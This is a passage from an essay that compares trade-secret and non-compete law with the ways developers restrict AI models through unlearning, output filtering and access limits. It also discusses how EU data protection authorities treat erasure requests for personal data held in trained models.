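| Employee keeps skill and secret | The employer | Nobody, since it forbids nothing |
| Inevitable disclosure | The employer, once the order ends | The worker, without having agreed to it |
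| Non-compete | The employer, once it ends | The worker and firms that want to hire |
| Paid leave | The employer, once it ends | The employer, in wages, and the worker, whose skills may get out of date |
| Broad confidentiality agreement | The employer, if it can't prove misuse | The worker, perhaps for life |
| Developer accepts the hazard | The public, or the person whose data the model has stored | Nobody, since it forbids nothing |
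| Developer gives up adjacent knowledge | The public, if some of the target remains | Researchers, students and patients |
| Developer suppresses outputs | The public or the person, if somebody gets round it | Researchers whose questions it blocks |
| Developer limits access | The public, if an approved user misuses the model | Researchers who can't get approval |

Paid leave is the only one of these responses that puts much of the burden on the party that wants the restriction. A developer that restricts its model may lose some customers, but people who needed the missing knowledge bear most of the loss.

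Suppression has an advantage over removing a whole field, because a researcher who gets a refusal knows something is missing and can complain or look elsewhere. A model that has lost much of its knowledge of virology may instead give her a fluent but wrong answer, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did about medicine.

Restrictions can also be temporary when the danger is temporary. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer might let defenders use it first, so they can repair the flaws before others get access. This is much like garden leave, because a flaw is far less useful to attackers after most people have installed the repair. A method for making a biological virus more dangerous doesn't go out of date like that, so a delay would mainly give governments and laboratories time to prepare.

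### Should a model's general skill get the benefit of the doubt?

When general skill can't be separated from a trade secret, the law favors preserving the skill, to protect employees' ability to earn a living and competition between firms. Neither reason applies directly to a model, so developers can't rely on the law's preference alone to justify preserving skill that they can't separate from the unlearning target.

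A model's users have similar interests, though usually weaker ones. A virologist whose AI system won't discuss her field may fall behind colleagues in other fields, but she can still practise her profession, whereas Redmond could not start his new job. Restricted access could also reduce competition, because a three-person start-up may be unable to afford the paperwork and security controls that vetting requires, while a large university can. If only big institutions get the full model, the restrictions could protect them from competitors, much as non-competes protect established firms.

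The mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. If a court wrongly lets an employee use a secret, one firm loses money, and it may recover some of that in damages. If a developer wrongly leaves dangerous knowledge in a public model, everybody who uses the model can get it, and damages could not reverse an epidemic. The law can favour the employee partly because the harm it risks is commercial. For knowledge that could help to kill large numbers of people, it is reasonable to reverse that preference and remove the knowledge, even if the model loses some legitimate ability.

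For a purely commercial secret, the law's preference makes more sense. If the bakery's recipe can't be removed without removing the model's knowledge of scalding flour, the developer should probably leave both in the model, and the bakery should seek compensation from the developer. Otherwise, bakers who never saw the recipe would lose useful information because of the developer's mistake.

The employer's burden of isolating the secret applies to machine unlearning better than the preference does. Even a developer with good reasons for a broad restriction can state what it is meant to cover and report how much the model's performance on neighbouring subjects has dropped. Without that information, a virologist can't tell whether the model fails to help with her field because the developer deliberately restricted it or because the filter was built carelessly.

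### Does suppression count as erasure?

Private data raises a different problem, because the person it describes may have a legal right to have it removed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data. How this right applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data, and European authorities have given different answers to that question.

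Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. It concluded that the right to erasure doesn't apply to the model itself, though it can apply to the inputs and outputs of a chatbot built on the model. On this view, a good output filter could be all Ana needs to stop a chatbot from saying that she is Ben's sister.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter position in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must cover every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If the training was unlawful, an authority may order the developer to erase the data or, in some cases,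 the whole model. The Board lists output filters as a possible safeguard and mentions unlearning as a way to address complaints that a model has memorised someone's data.

By that standard, hiding a fact about Ana would often not be enough if the weights are public. Anyone who downloaded the model could try to read the fact from its internal activity, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did with their decoder. The developer has a stronger case for calling the risk insignificant if the weights are private and the filter is hard to bypass. The authority has to judge the particular model and how people can use it.

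France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave more practical guidance in 2025. If a model contains personal data, the developer should consider retraining it without the data. Where that would be disproportionate, filtering the outputs can be acceptable if the developer shows that the filter is effective and robust. The CNIL also prefers general rules against revealing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist would require the developer to keep a list of the people who had asked to be forgotten.

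Removing the data from the weights is not always better for privacy. Marino and colleagues warn that unlearning one person's data can expose information about others whose data remains. Unlearning can also remove information about a person so thoroughly that the gap in the model's answers reveals that the person was in the training data. For example, if a chatbot can answer questions about everybody in Ana's family except Ana, her employer may well suspect that her data was removed.
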